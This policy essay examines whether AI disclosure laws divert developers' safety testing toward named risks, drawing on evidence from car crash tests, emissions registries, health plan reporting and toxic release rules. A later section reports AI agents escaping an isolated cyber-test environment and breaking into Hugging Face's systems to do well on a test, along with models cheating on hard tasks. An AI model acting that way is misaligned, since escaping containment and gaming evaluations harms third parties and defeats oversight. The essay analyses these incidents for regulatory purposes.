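Launching a test sooner can also mean revising its ratings later. IIHS launched the rear-seat test with simpler scoring while it was still checking a new measure. IIHS says this let it start encouraging improvements a year earlier. When it later changed the scoring, the Subaru Ascent dropped from good to acceptable and the Nissan Murano rose from poor to marginal, though neither car had changed, IIHS reports in *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs*. The number of good midsize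 SUVs in the first group fell from four to three. Car buyers can tolerate such changes, but a company facing a million-dollar fine over a test result would probably sue.

IIHS didn't rotate its tests or keep them secret, so its experience can't show whether an approach like Lazear's hidden police patrols would work for cars. It did show that an occasional surprise is useful. In 2012 and 2016, the first round of tests revealed how well existing designs handled a crash their makers hadn't been designing for, which later rounds can't do. The 2016 study took nine crashes. A government AI evaluator could similarly rerun a published test in another language, or with the dangerous request spread over several conversations, without making every variation part of the official score.

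## When firms choose their own measures

Car makers could do well in a crash test by strengthening one side of a car because they knew exactly where the barrier would hit. If a rule lets each firm pick its own test, there is no common target. But a firm can then choose a measure on which it already does well, which gives it little reason to improve or to move staff away from other risks. Free choice may therefore avoid displacement mostly because it requires little of firms. American power companies with this freedom reported emission cuts while their emissions rose, and many health plans with poor scores stopped publishing them. The most encouraging results come from factories that had to write their own plans and also report their pollution in a fixed form.

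### The case for choice

Firms usually know their own risks better than a regulator does, and those risks differ between firms. A test for emotional dependence among users would reveal a lot about a companion chatbot and very little about a coding tool. Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* reports a model of when it is cheaper to make firms manage their own risks than to set them a standard. In the model, self-management tends to be cheaper when firms differ widely, the risk is hard to measure, its size is uncertain, and the regulator would need a lot of information to write a good rule. Frontier AI fits these conditions fairly well. The model also requires that planning reduces the risk, which is harder to establish for AI.

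A firm can also measure a harm that no official has named. If people start using a chatbot in place of a doctor, the developer may see this in its records long before a legislature hears about it.

A test also stops helping anyone choose between models once they all score 98 out of 100, but a firm can replace its own test within weeks. Matisoff (2011), in *Which Type of Sunlight is the Best Disinfectant?*, makes a similar point about the Carbon Disclosure Project, a nonprofit scheme that asks companies about their emissions on behalf of investors. The project expanded or reorganised its questions every year, while government schemes needed legislation or formal rule-making to change theirs.

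All this assumes that the firm wants to find out about its risks and tell people. A firm that would rather look good can use the same freedom to pick a flattering measure. Outsiders then can't compare it with its rivals, and if it drops the measure after a bad year, they can't compare it with its own past results either.

### A registry with few rules

The US Department of Energy's voluntary greenhouse gas registry, set up in 1994, gave companies about as much choice as a reporting scheme can. A company that took part could:

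- report on the whole firm or on a single project, and decide where the project's boundaries lay
- measure its reduction from a past level of emissions or from a hypothetical one
- report a fall in total emissions or in emissions per unit of output
- claim reductions made elsewhere, for example by its customers, or carbon absorbed by trees it had planted

Suppose a utility improves an old coal plant, cutting its emissions by 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and then opens a new unit that emits 500,000. The utility's total emissions rise by 300,000 tonnes a year, but it can truthfully report a 200,000-tonne reduction at the old plant. Similarly, if its emissions grow by 5 per cent while its output grows by 10 per cent, it can report that emissions per unit of electricity fell by about 4.5 per cent.

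According to NRDC, an environmental campaign group, a hundred power companies had reported emissions "reductions" from more than 450 projects by 1999, even though the electricity industry's annual emissions were then about 20 per cent higher than in 1990.

*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared the reductions that utilities reported with their actual emissions. As a group, participating utilities reported reductions while their emissions rose, and emissions fell at utilities that didn't take part. The news site Grist described what appears to be an earlier version of the research, which found that emissions had actually gone up in 323 of 550 reports. Grist presents this as about 60 per cent of companies, but it is a share of reports.

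This doesn't show that joining the registry made utilities pollute more. Participants tended to be large companies under strong regulatory pressure, and they may have been growing faster anyway. Kim and Lyon found that participation had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity. So the registry seems to be a case of gaming, with no sign that reporting drew effort away from anything else.

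Manufacturers could join the same registry. In *Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih matched participating factories with similar ones that hadn't joined, using confidential census data. They found no reduction in direct emissions from fossil fuels, but participants spent 4 to 8 per cent less on electricity, and the saving lasted at least three years. Most registry participants also belonged to other government programmes, which could have produced some of the saving.

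#### Companies that understated their cuts

Flattery wasn't the only way to use the registry's freedom. In a later study, Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, followed 54 participating utilities from 1995 to 2003 and measured how far each company's report strayed from the truth:

deviation = (reported reduction − actual reduction) / reported reduction

The utility with the new coal unit reported a cut of 200,000 tonnes although its emissions rose by 300,000, so its deviation is (200,000 + 300,000) / 200,000 = 2.5. A utility that cut 300,000 tonnes and reported only 200,000 would have a deviation of −0.5. Kim and Lyon counted only reductions that the companies claimed at their own plants, so tree planting can't explain the gaps.

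Many utilities exaggerated their emission cuts, but many others understated them. Kim and Lyon argue that growing utilities exaggerate because they need permits for new plants and want regulators to think well of them, while utilities in deregulated markets understate because they worry more about shareholders, who may regard emission cuts as a waste of money. Growth, deregulation, and low profits under deregulation significantly affected whether companies overstated or understated their cuts. Growth and profits mattered less where outsiders, such as regulators or environmental groups, were watching more closely.

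Kim and Lyon could check the voluntary reports only because utilities also had to tell the federal energy regulator how much fuel they burned. A company officer had to certify those figures, with penalties for getting them wrong, and the carbon in the fuel gives a good estimate of carbon dioxide emissions. Comparing the voluntary reports with these compulsory, fixed-form records revealed the selective reporting. AI developers' chosen tests have no equivalent check, since outsiders can't work out how dangerous a model is from how much electricity it uses.

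### Health plans that stopped publishing

American health maintenance organisations (HMOs) are insurers that provide care through their own network of doctors and hospitals. In the 1990s the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which accredits HMOs, scored them on standard measures such as the share of children with all their vaccinations. Each HMO could decide whether to publish its scores, but couldn't choose the measures.

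McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues (2002, *Journal of the American Medical Association*) checked which health plans that had published their quality scores still did so a year later.

| | 1997 to 1998 | 1998 to 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans publishing in the first year | 329 | 292 |
| Plans that withdrew the next year | 161 (49%) | 67 (23%) |
| Odds of withdrawing, worst third against best third | 3.6 times as high | 5.7 times as high |

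If, for example, 30 of every 100 good plans withdrew, odds 3.6 times as high would mean that about 61 of every 100 poor plans did. The 5.7 figure is much less precise, with a plausible range from 2.7 to 17.7.

Just over half of the plans that withdrew kept collecting scores and sending them to NCQA but refused to let the public see them, so the expense of collecting data can't be the main reason they withdrew. It may still have mattered to some executives, and some may have thought their scores were unfair. McCormick and colleagues used each plan's score from the year before it withdrew, because later scores were secret. They think this understates the pattern, since a poor plan that had improved would probably have kept publishing.

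Withdrawals can also make a whole industry appear to improve. If five plans score 80 and five score 50, the average is 65. If four of the weak plans then stop publishing, the average of the remaining six is 75, although no patient's care has changed.

Economic theory predicts that almost every firm will publish its results if customers notice silence and can go elsewhere. The best firm publishes, and customers assume that the silent ones are worse. The second-best firm then publishes to set itself apart, and so on, until only the very worst has anything to gain from silence. These conditions often didn't hold for health plans, because many American employers offered their staff only one plan, and even large employers chose mostly on price.

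Even with standard measures, the HMOs could still choose whether to count vaccinations from payment records alone or search patients' charts as well. Searching the charts usually gave a higher score. AI developers have far more freedom when they decide which tools to give a model and how many attempts to allow it.

NCQA's president, Margaret O'Kane, replied that the criticism was out of date. From 1999 NCQA required every accredited plan to publish its scores. By 2002, she wrote, 85 per cent of the HMOs in its database published them, and only five plans had dropped out since the year before, all of them unaccredited. NCQA had an interest in defending the scheme, and its database doesn't include plans that never submitted scores. Still, making publication a condition of accreditation, which plans cared about, seems to have largely stopped the withdrawals.

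### Making everyone take part

Massachusetts made a similar change with its nursing homes. The state surveyed residents' families about food, staff, activities and other parts of daily life, and published the results. Homes could opt out of the first survey, in 2005, and about a third did. The 2007 and 2009 surveys were compulsory. *Does Mandating Nursing Home Participation in Quality Reporting Make a Difference?* (Mukamel, Ye and colleagues, 2015) compared 265 homes that took part in 2005 with 122 that opted out.

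The state collected the 2007 data only two months after the law changed, so they mostly describe care given while homes could still opt out. The homes that had opted out were worse on every measure. By 2009 they had improved more than the volunteers on all eight satisfaction scores that the researchers analysed, although only four of the differences were even weakly statistically significant.

State inspectors' citations weren't part of the survey, so they offer a rough check for displacement. Citations fell in both groups. They fell more in the homes that had stayed out, though again the difference was only weakly significant. Staffing changed by about the same amount in both groups. Homes newly required to report on family satisfaction therefore don't seem to have neglected what inspectors look for.

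I don't put much weight on this, because homes that start out worse have more room to improve and there was no comparison with homes in other states. The survey also asked families whether they would recommend the home to a friend, and on that question the homes that had stayed out improved less than the volunteers. Mukamel and colleagues mention this but leave the question out of their main results because it used a different scale.

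### Targets in loans and bonds

With sustainability-linked loans and bonds, what the borrower pays depends partly on a measure it helps to choose. The borrower typically proposes an indicator, such as emissions per tonne of cement, and a target for a certain year. If it misses the target, it pays a slightly higher interest rate. Some loans also lower the rate if it meets the target.

Suppose a company borrows $500 million, and missing the target adds 0.25 percentage points to the rate for the last three years. That costs $1.25 million a year, or $3.75 million in all. If hitting the target would cost $20 million, the company saves money by missing it. A bigger penalty would make the target harder to ignore, but it would give the company more reason to propose an easy one. An AI developer that can be fined for breaking its own safety framework has the same reason to promise little.

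Lenders can compare a proposed target with the borrower's past record. If emissions have been falling by 3 per cent a year, a promise to cut them by 14 per cent in five years only continues the trend. Lenders can also check whether the indicator covers the main harm. A bank that promises to use less electricity in its offices may be leaving out the coal mines it finances. The share of borrowers that hit their targets is a poor guide to whether such loans work, because easy targets would also produce a high share. These points follow from how the contracts work and don't show how often borrowers choose weak targets.

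Companies also set targets with no money attached. The Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group, examined 23 of the most polluting American utilities using data up to 2023. Almost all would have to cut emissions faster to reach their own net-zero goals, and 11 had slowed their cuts since 2017. The goals alone haven't kept these utilities on schedule, though they still have time to catch up. A company that falls short of an ambitious goal may also do more good than one that meets an easy one.

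### Plans that the law requires and the firm writes

During the 1990s, fourteen American states required factories to plan how to prevent toxic pollution and to file public reports on their progress, but let them set their own goals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, calls rules like this "management-based regulation" because they require a firm to manage a risk without dictating the method or the result. California's AI law is similar because a developer must write and follow a safety framework but can decide what goes in it.

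Bennear compared just over 31,000 factories in states with and without such laws, allowing for differences in the plants, other regulations and residents' attitudes to the environment. According to Stavins and Miller's summary, factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases by 30 per cent more than the others. Bennear reports that they were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, another study of state pollution-prevention programmes, puts the effect lower, at 11 to 15 per cent of the average facility's releases.

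Large factories in every state already had to report their releases of over 300 chemicals to a federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory. So Bennear compared factories that only had to report these fixed figures with factories that also had to write a plan. Her result is good evidence that planning adds something to fixed reporting, but little evidence of what planning would achieve without it. The annual progress reports also made it easier to compare factories in the same industry, which Stavins and Miller think may have helped.

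#### Chemicals that dropped out of the count

Some of the reported fall in pollution wasn't real. A factory had to report a chemical only if it used more than a set amount. Stavins and Miller give the example of an imaginary factory that releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals. The next year it releases 495 pounds of the first, and its use of the second drops just below the reporting threshold. Its reported releases fall from 1,000 pounds to 495, but if it still releases 500 pounds of the second chemical, its actual releases are 995 pounds.

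In Massachusetts, factories that stopped reporting a chemical could say why, and about a third did. Researchers used those answers, and the amounts the factories had been using, to estimate that reporting thresholds could account for up to 40 per cent of the state's apparent decline in releases. That is an upper limit because it assumes that factories which dropped below the threshold kept releasing as much as before indefinitely. Rankings were affected too, and sorting factories into four groups by their reported releases could put a factory in the wrong group 45 per cent of the time.

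Closer checking can raise reported figures. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* finds that when regulators get better at monitoring, reported releases may rise or fall, depending on how well the regulators can verify them. A factory that expects an inspector may report a leak it would otherwise have left out. An AI developer could likewise report more incidents after an audit because it is being more honest, even if its models are no more dangerous.

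Bennear's study doesn't show whether planning led factories to neglect other risks. It measured only the chemicals in the federal database, so it would have missed a factory that switched to an unlisted chemical or let its workplace safety slip.

### Has anyone compared the two directly?

Nobody seems to have compared a required measure with a self-chosen one for the same risk in similar firms. An ideal experiment would require a random half of the firms to report a fixed measure and let the rest choose their own. Researchers would then compare the two groups on the reported risk and on several risks that neither group had to report.

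In the closest study, Matisoff looked at American power plants covered by two kinds of carbon reporting: the voluntary Carbon Disclosure Project, and compulsory reporting to state governments, which 18 states had introduced by 2010. He matched the firms in each scheme with similar firms outside it. Plants whose owners took part in the voluntary scheme reduced their carbon intensity, but plants in the compulsory schemes didn't. Neither kind of scheme affected total emissions.

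This is weaker evidence for voluntary reporting than it first appears. The Carbon Disclosure Project sent companies a common questionnaire, so they chose whether to answer but not what to measure. Managers who agreed to answer may already have been planning to run their plants more efficiently, and matching can't fully rule that out. The two schemes also had different readers. Investors could search the project's database, although it was starting to charge for access, while anyone who wanted the compulsory data had to get them from state energy offices, which didn't always put them online. Matisoff thinks private schemes may do better because they have more reason to make their data easy to use.

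The Department of Energy's registry was voluntary too, but Kim and Lyon found that joining it had no significant effect on how a utility's carbon intensity changed. Whether a scheme is compulsory may therefore matter less than whether all participants answer the same questions and whether anyone reads the answers. This is only a reasonable guess, because it rests on comparing separate studies that used different methods.

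### A common core with room for other risks

A rule could combine the two approaches by having every developer run a few named evaluations under the same conditions and publish the results. Each developer would also have to look for other serious risks, choose how to measure them, and explain its choices and what it had left out. The EU code already does part of this, since it names four risks and has companies look for others. But companies choose the tests even for the named risks, so their results aren't comparable.

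The factories Bennear studied offer the closest test of this arrangement, since they reported core measures to a federal database and also made their own plans. But pollution is easier to count than most harms from AI, and nobody has compared the combination with self-chosen measures alone.

The common core would make it harder to withdraw quietly or to report only the best project. Britain's carbon rule for listed companies did something similar by requiring a worldwide total as well as a ratio of emissions to activity. The open part could cover harms that the core's designers hadn't thought of. It would also let officials compare which risks developers list, even where their scores aren't comparable. If two developers list self-harm and a third with a similar chatbot doesn't, officials could ask the third why.

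A developer could still abandon a self-chosen measure after a bad result. The rule could allow the switch if the developer explains why and reports the old and new measures side by side once. When CMS changed how it counted antipsychotic use, it published the national rate under both methods, so readers could see how much of the increase came from the new method.

The bigger danger is that one part of the rule draws effort away from another. If the named evaluations have deadlines and fines, while officials accept any explanation for a thin list of other risks, busy testers will work on the named evaluations, and the company will copy the same few paragraphs about other risks from one report to the next. In the multitask model, a firm gains more from work on the other risks when an official can reject a weak explanation. That official needs to know enough about AI to recognise a weak explanation,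 and few people in government do.

Keeping the core set of named evaluations small would also help with this. If four evaluations occupy half of a developer's testers, the other half can still look for risks nobody has named. Forty would probably leave no testers free to do that unless the developer hired more people.

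## What AI developers test and report, before and after the laws

Nobody has yet measured whether the new laws changed how AI developers divide their safety work. Most research on what developers report stops before January 2026, when California's law took effect. That research shows earlier trends that any later study will have to separate from the laws' effects, such as developers publishing less about bias and environmental impact.

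### Reporting on social harms fell before the laws

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored the reports that developers released with 186 models on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. For each topic, a report got 0 if it didn't cover the topic and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation. The American disclosure laws don't name any of these topics. The yearly averages below are calculated from the study's quarterly figures.

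| Year of release | Models | All seven topics | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

The mix of companies changed from year to year, so newcomers that report little could explain some of the fall. But individual companies also reported less over time. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one, and Google's and Anthropic's reporting changed in a similar way.

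Disclosure laws are unlikely to have caused the drop in reporting. Environmental reporting fell most sharply between 2022 and 2023, while the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. In ten interviews, model developers gave other reasons. One said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies avoided environmental figures because they didn't want to look bad.

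A third remark is closer to the multitask model. An interviewee at a for-profit developer said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If so, naming a risk in law would get it tested, but the company wouldn't necessarily stop testing something else.

In the third quarter of 2025, when the EU's duties began, the average score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 and the overall average rose from 0.28 to 0.66. Displacement would have lowered both averages. But only 11 models came out that quarter, so a few thorough reports could have caused the increases.

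Outside researchers averaged 2.64 on the same scale, against 0.77 for developers. The comparison seems to favour outside researchers, because Reuel and colleagues found their studies by searching for work on each topic, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every topic it left out. Outsiders can test a released model for bias, but they need the developer to tell them how much energy the training used or what the moderators earned. Only 8 per cent of developers' reports mentioned labour conditions.

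All these scores describe what companies wrote, not what they tested.

### Public benchmarks mostly covered other harms

Developers' reports also include scores on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that anyone can run. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that the EU code lists for developers to consider. The researchers used an AI model to do the sorting, after checking it against experts' labels on 597 questions.

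| What the question tests | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Cyberattacks | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Evading human oversight, self-replication, or AI research | 0 |

These benchmarks almost entirely cover harms that the American laws leave out. But much of this coverage was incidental, because most of the questions in the first row come from a general-knowledge exam, where the researchers treated a wrong answer as a sign that the model makes things up. One specialised benchmark supplied 96 per cent of the bias questions.

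Prandi and colleagues also left out the tests that developers build themselves, where most work on weapons and loss of control takes place. A study of displacement has to include both public benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests, because someone who counted only the benchmarks would conclude that developers ignore biological weapons, and someone who counted only the dangerous-capability tests would conclude that they ignore bias.

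### Two scorecards

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to the effects of their products. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Still, some companies did publish less. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training computation, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

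Companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as their usage policies. Companies that sign may already be more open. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports that transparency declined in 2025, apparently based on the same index, and that developers of frontier models rarely publish results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

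Another scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, was published both before and after California's law took effect. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the earlier edition in December 2025. The later edition (Future of Life Institute, 2026) was published in July and uses evidence up to 3 June. For that edition, seven experts graded nine companies, eight of which were also in the earlier one. Of those eight, one company's grade rose, three stayed the same and four fell.

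The panel's grades showed no general improvement in the law's first five months. But the grades are a rough measure, because experts set their own weights, one panel member was new, and the July edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The institute also campaigns for stricter regulation.

The scorecard could narrow companies' attention, as a law could. Its indicator for dangerous-capability tests prioritises biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improving AI, and models that deceive or pursue the wrong goals. A developer that built an excellent test for eating-disorder risks would gain little on that indicator. One panel member criticised companies for defining dangerous capabilities too narrowly and not explaining how they choose risks.

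### What the system cards test

The Future of Life Institute also summarised what each company reported about its current flagship model. The table shows the conclusions of the five companies that have published safety frameworks. xAI's report came out in November 2025 and the others in 2026.

| Model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Needs at least the third of Anthropic's safeguard levels; below the threshold for novel weapons | No formal threshold; about as capable as the previous version |
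| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | "High", below "Critical" | "High", below "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the alert threshold | Above the alert threshold, below the critical level |
| Meta, Muse Spark | "High risk" without safeguards, "moderate or lower" with them | "Moderate" |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Test results, no risk level | Test results, no risk level |

Every company in the table tests for the weapons and cyber risks that the American laws name, but most did so before the laws existed. The companies rate these risks on different scales. OpenAI defined its "High" level and Meta its "high risk" level independently, and the two reports give no way to convert one into the other.

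Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows that a developer's self-chosen measure can move far from testing. The company asks whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, which it tracks with an index of model capabilities, and whether the model could replace its senior researchers. Its Responsible Scaling Officer judges the second question by talking to staff and watching how they work, which outsiders can't repeat. Anthropic also ran task-based tests but didn't use them for the decision.

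Fixed tests can also become too easy as models improve. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96 per cent of the tasks in one well-known set of hacking exercises, and GPT-5.5 did so well on OpenAI's set that its scores no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. A law that had named either set two years earlier would now be out of date.

The other four companies on the scorecard, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai, reported almost nothing about weapons or cyber risk. But in the data from Reuel and colleagues, DeepSeek's reports averaged 0.77 for social harms, slightly above OpenAI's 0.74 and well above Anthropic's 0.51. Google averaged 1.30 and also tests for severe risks. Companies evidently specialised in different harms before any law required them to, and anyone who simply compares them now could mistake this specialisation for an effect of the laws.

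### New tests for mental health

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had introduced new tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm with GPT-5.3 Instant, and that it now runs them before every major launch. The earlier tests had the model give one reply in a fixed dialogue, while the new ones use a simulated user who reacts to what the model says, so testers can see whether a long conversation gradually goes wrong. OpenAI also set aside $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health.

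None of the three state laws requires this work. Lawsuits are a more likely reason for it. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they say chatbots encouraged. In one case, the parents of a boy named Adam Raine allege that OpenAI weakened its safeguards over time. In the multitask model, lawsuits like these can offset a disclosure law's tendency to draw effort away from unreported risks.

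This is OpenAI's description of its own tests, and it doesn't include the number of people who worked on them. OpenAI might have done even more without disclosures to prepare. But at about the time California's law took effect, this large developer was publishing more about a harm the law doesn't name, which makes a strong, general displacement effect less likely.

### Manipulation, a risk that only Europe names

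Manipulation is a useful test case because the EU code names it but the American laws don't. An AI model might manipulate people by running a political campaign under false identities or by talking a lonely user into handing over their savings.

OpenAI's safety framework tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks until April 2025, when the company removed it and said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as through its usage rules. In July 2025 the EU code named harmful manipulation as one of its four specified risks, and in September Google added a threshold for it to its framework. By mid-2026 Meta's safety report for Muse Spark covered weapons and cyberattacks in detail, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that it had no evaluations of manipulation.

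OpenAI made its decision five months before California's law passed, so it can't have been responding to that law. The decision shows that a developer will drop a category from its framework without any legal pressure. Google's addition is to be expected if naming a risk draws attention to it, but two months is a short time to design a threshold, and the company may have been planning one anyway. Meta, which had refused to sign the code, fits the same pattern. But Meta differs from Google in many other ways, and three companies are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

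OpenAI signed the code, so it must assess manipulation for the European AI Office even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. The assessment need not be public, so OpenAI may still be testing for manipulation but no longer publishing the results. Its new tests for emotional reliance also overlap with manipulation, even if OpenAI doesn't label them that way.

How much testing there is for harmful manipulation depends heavily on how the term is defined. In one count, Prandi and colleagues found that 88 per cent of benchmark questions bear on it, because they included questions about made-up facts and discrimination. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 per cent, directly test manipulation, persuasion or deception. If a rule told developers only to "assess manipulation", a company could comply with a fact-checking benchmark it already runs.

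If California's law drew effort away from testing for manipulation, such testing should fall from 2026 at developers that must follow the law, and fall less where the EU code also applies. But the same large developers sell in both places. A company that builds a manipulation test to comply with the EU code will also have it available for its American releases, so the code could hide any displacement caused by the American rules.

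### Compliance documents and voluntary policies

Anthropic now has two documents that set out how it manages severe risks. The older one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, began as a voluntary promise. Anthropic wrote the other, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's voluntary policy committed it to pausing development if its safeguards fell short, whatever its competitors did. According to the Future of Life Institute, the February 2026 rewrite commits Anthropic only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The reviewers say OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says voluntary safety rules are eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

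The evidence that California's fines for breaking a framework caused the retreat is weak. Competition explains it better, and the companies' own wording points to that. In April 2025, before the Californian law passed, OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its requirements in response to competitors. Anthropic's separate compliance document lets it make cautious promises where fines apply and bolder ones in a document where they don't, yet it weakened the bolder document. Lawyers may still have worried that a state would hold the company to both.

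The retreat from pledges to pause isn't displacement either. Those pledges cover what a company does after a worrying test result, and the tests mostly concern the named risks. If the laws had been drawing effort towards those risks, we would expect the promises about them to get firmer.

In other respects, the laws seem to have broadened what companies write down. California's law names cyberattacks, so Anthropic must address them in its compliance document, even though its voluntary policy has no formal threshold for them. The Future of Life Institute also reports that five developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though its reviewers found few measurable thresholds in them. One reviewer said Meta's framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk", a change worth checking for in later versions.

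### AI agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents built on two of the models, one of them unreleased, escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They seem to have been looking for information that would help them do well in the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

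Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the state laws may not have required OpenAI to report it. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same words, though only California's law was in force at the time. Three of the four kinds of incident involve injury, death or enormous damage, and this one caused none. The fourth kind has several conditions:

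- The model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls.
- It does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The second condition was arguably met, since OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company. The first depends on whether the agents hid what they were doing, which wasn't publicly known when Arnold and Llerena wrote. They think the third is the hardest to meet, because the breach hurt nobody and cost little. Even if the incident had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to file little more than a date and a short summary. OpenAI had no clear duty to publish its account, and did so after the victim had gone public.

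#### Whether the published tests covered it

Cyberattacks and loss of control are both named risks, and OpenAI had tested extensively for cyberattacks. For GPT-5.5, released shortly before the models involved in the breach, it reported hacking exercises, simulated attacks on whole networks, and a search for flaws in widely used software. British and American government testers ran their own checks. Tests like these show whether a model can break into a system when told to, but not whether it will do so without being asked if that would help it finish a task.

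People in the field already knew this could happen. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had reported a few months earlier that models often tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI itself had said that using a model with strong hacking skills inside the company was a risk in its own right. It had also said that outside testers finished only after many teams at the company were using the model. One other company said in the survey that its outside tests came before such wide use.

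So the gap was within the risks the laws named, not in a harm they left out. This resembles the cars that were weaker on the passenger's side than the driver's, except that no official had told OpenAI which part of a risk to test. Naming a risk makes a developer test some part of it, but not necessarily the part that later goes wrong.

Arnold and Llerena also point out that disclosure can weaken work on the reported risk itself. If a developer has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, the developer can report less by looking less hard. They therefore favour minimum requirements. They also favour regular reports over reports tied to each release, because tying reports to releases can encourage companies to rush their tests before a launch.

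#### Where the extra staff came from

Anthropic, whose models also reached outside systems during tests, says it moved about 150 product engineers to work on its response. If so, much of the extra effort came from people who would otherwise have been building products. This resembles the mines that seem to have given up some output to improve safety.

The move is some evidence that a developer's safety budget can grow, which would limit the displacement of work on unreported risks. But Anthropic was responding to a serious failure that outsiders could see, and filing a quarterly summary puts far less pressure on a developer. The figure also doesn't show whether any safety researchers changed jobs at the same time. If 20 people who tested for bias had joined the 150 engineers, the company's statement could have been the same.

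### Government institutes narrowed their focus too

Britain and the United States both have government bodies that test AI models, often before release, and these bodies changed their priorities in 2025. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has similar priorities but puts more emphasis on competition with foreign AI.

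Their published work with developers fits these priorities. The American centre tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, and the British institute tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyberattacks. Reuel and colleagues looked for joint evaluations by developers and bodies such as the British institute, but excluded the ones they found because they dealt with subjects such as biosecurity, not social harms.

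Disclosure laws didn't cause this narrowing, though it resembles what critics of those laws worry about. Both governments acted before California passed its law, and Britain has no such law of its own. A change in political priorities is the more likely cause. The narrowing still affects what the laws do, because these two institutes are now less likely to notice if a developer neglects a harm that it doesn't have to report. They also keep some of their findings confidential, so other researchers can't easily see what they covered.

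The announcements describe priorities, but neither government has published figures showing how many people moved between subjects. An institute can also keep working on a subject that no longer appears in its press releases.

### What developers don't publish

No developer publishes how many people or how much computing time it devotes to each risk. The Future of Life Institute asked nine companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not give their sizes.

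Even complete answers wouldn't have shown how much effort went to each risk, because the question asked for staff by team. A team called "Preparedness" may work on several risks, and one person may test for both weapons and self-harm risks. Staff hours for each risk and computing time for each set of tests would be better measures. A test that one engineer runs automatically on thousands of processors may need far more computing time than one that ten specialists carry out by hand.

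Companies have reasons to keep these figures private. Rivals could use them to learn what a developer is working on, and a low number for self-harm would be awkward in court. An independent body could collect the figures in confidence and publish only industry totals. With so few developers, though, even a total might reveal one company's figure if that company did most of the work on a subject.

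### A study that could detect displacement

Researchers could start by collecting every system card and safety framework that developers have published since about 2023, including old versions, and recording what each says about 15 or 20 risks. The list would include risks named in every law, such as biological weapons, risks named only in European law, such as manipulation, and risks named in no law, such as self-harm.

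For each model and risk, the coders would note:

- whether the developer reports a test, and how much detail it gives on the 0-to-3 scale described above
- whether the test is new, or a repeat of one from an earlier model
- whether anyone outside the company took part
- whether a result could change the decision to release the model

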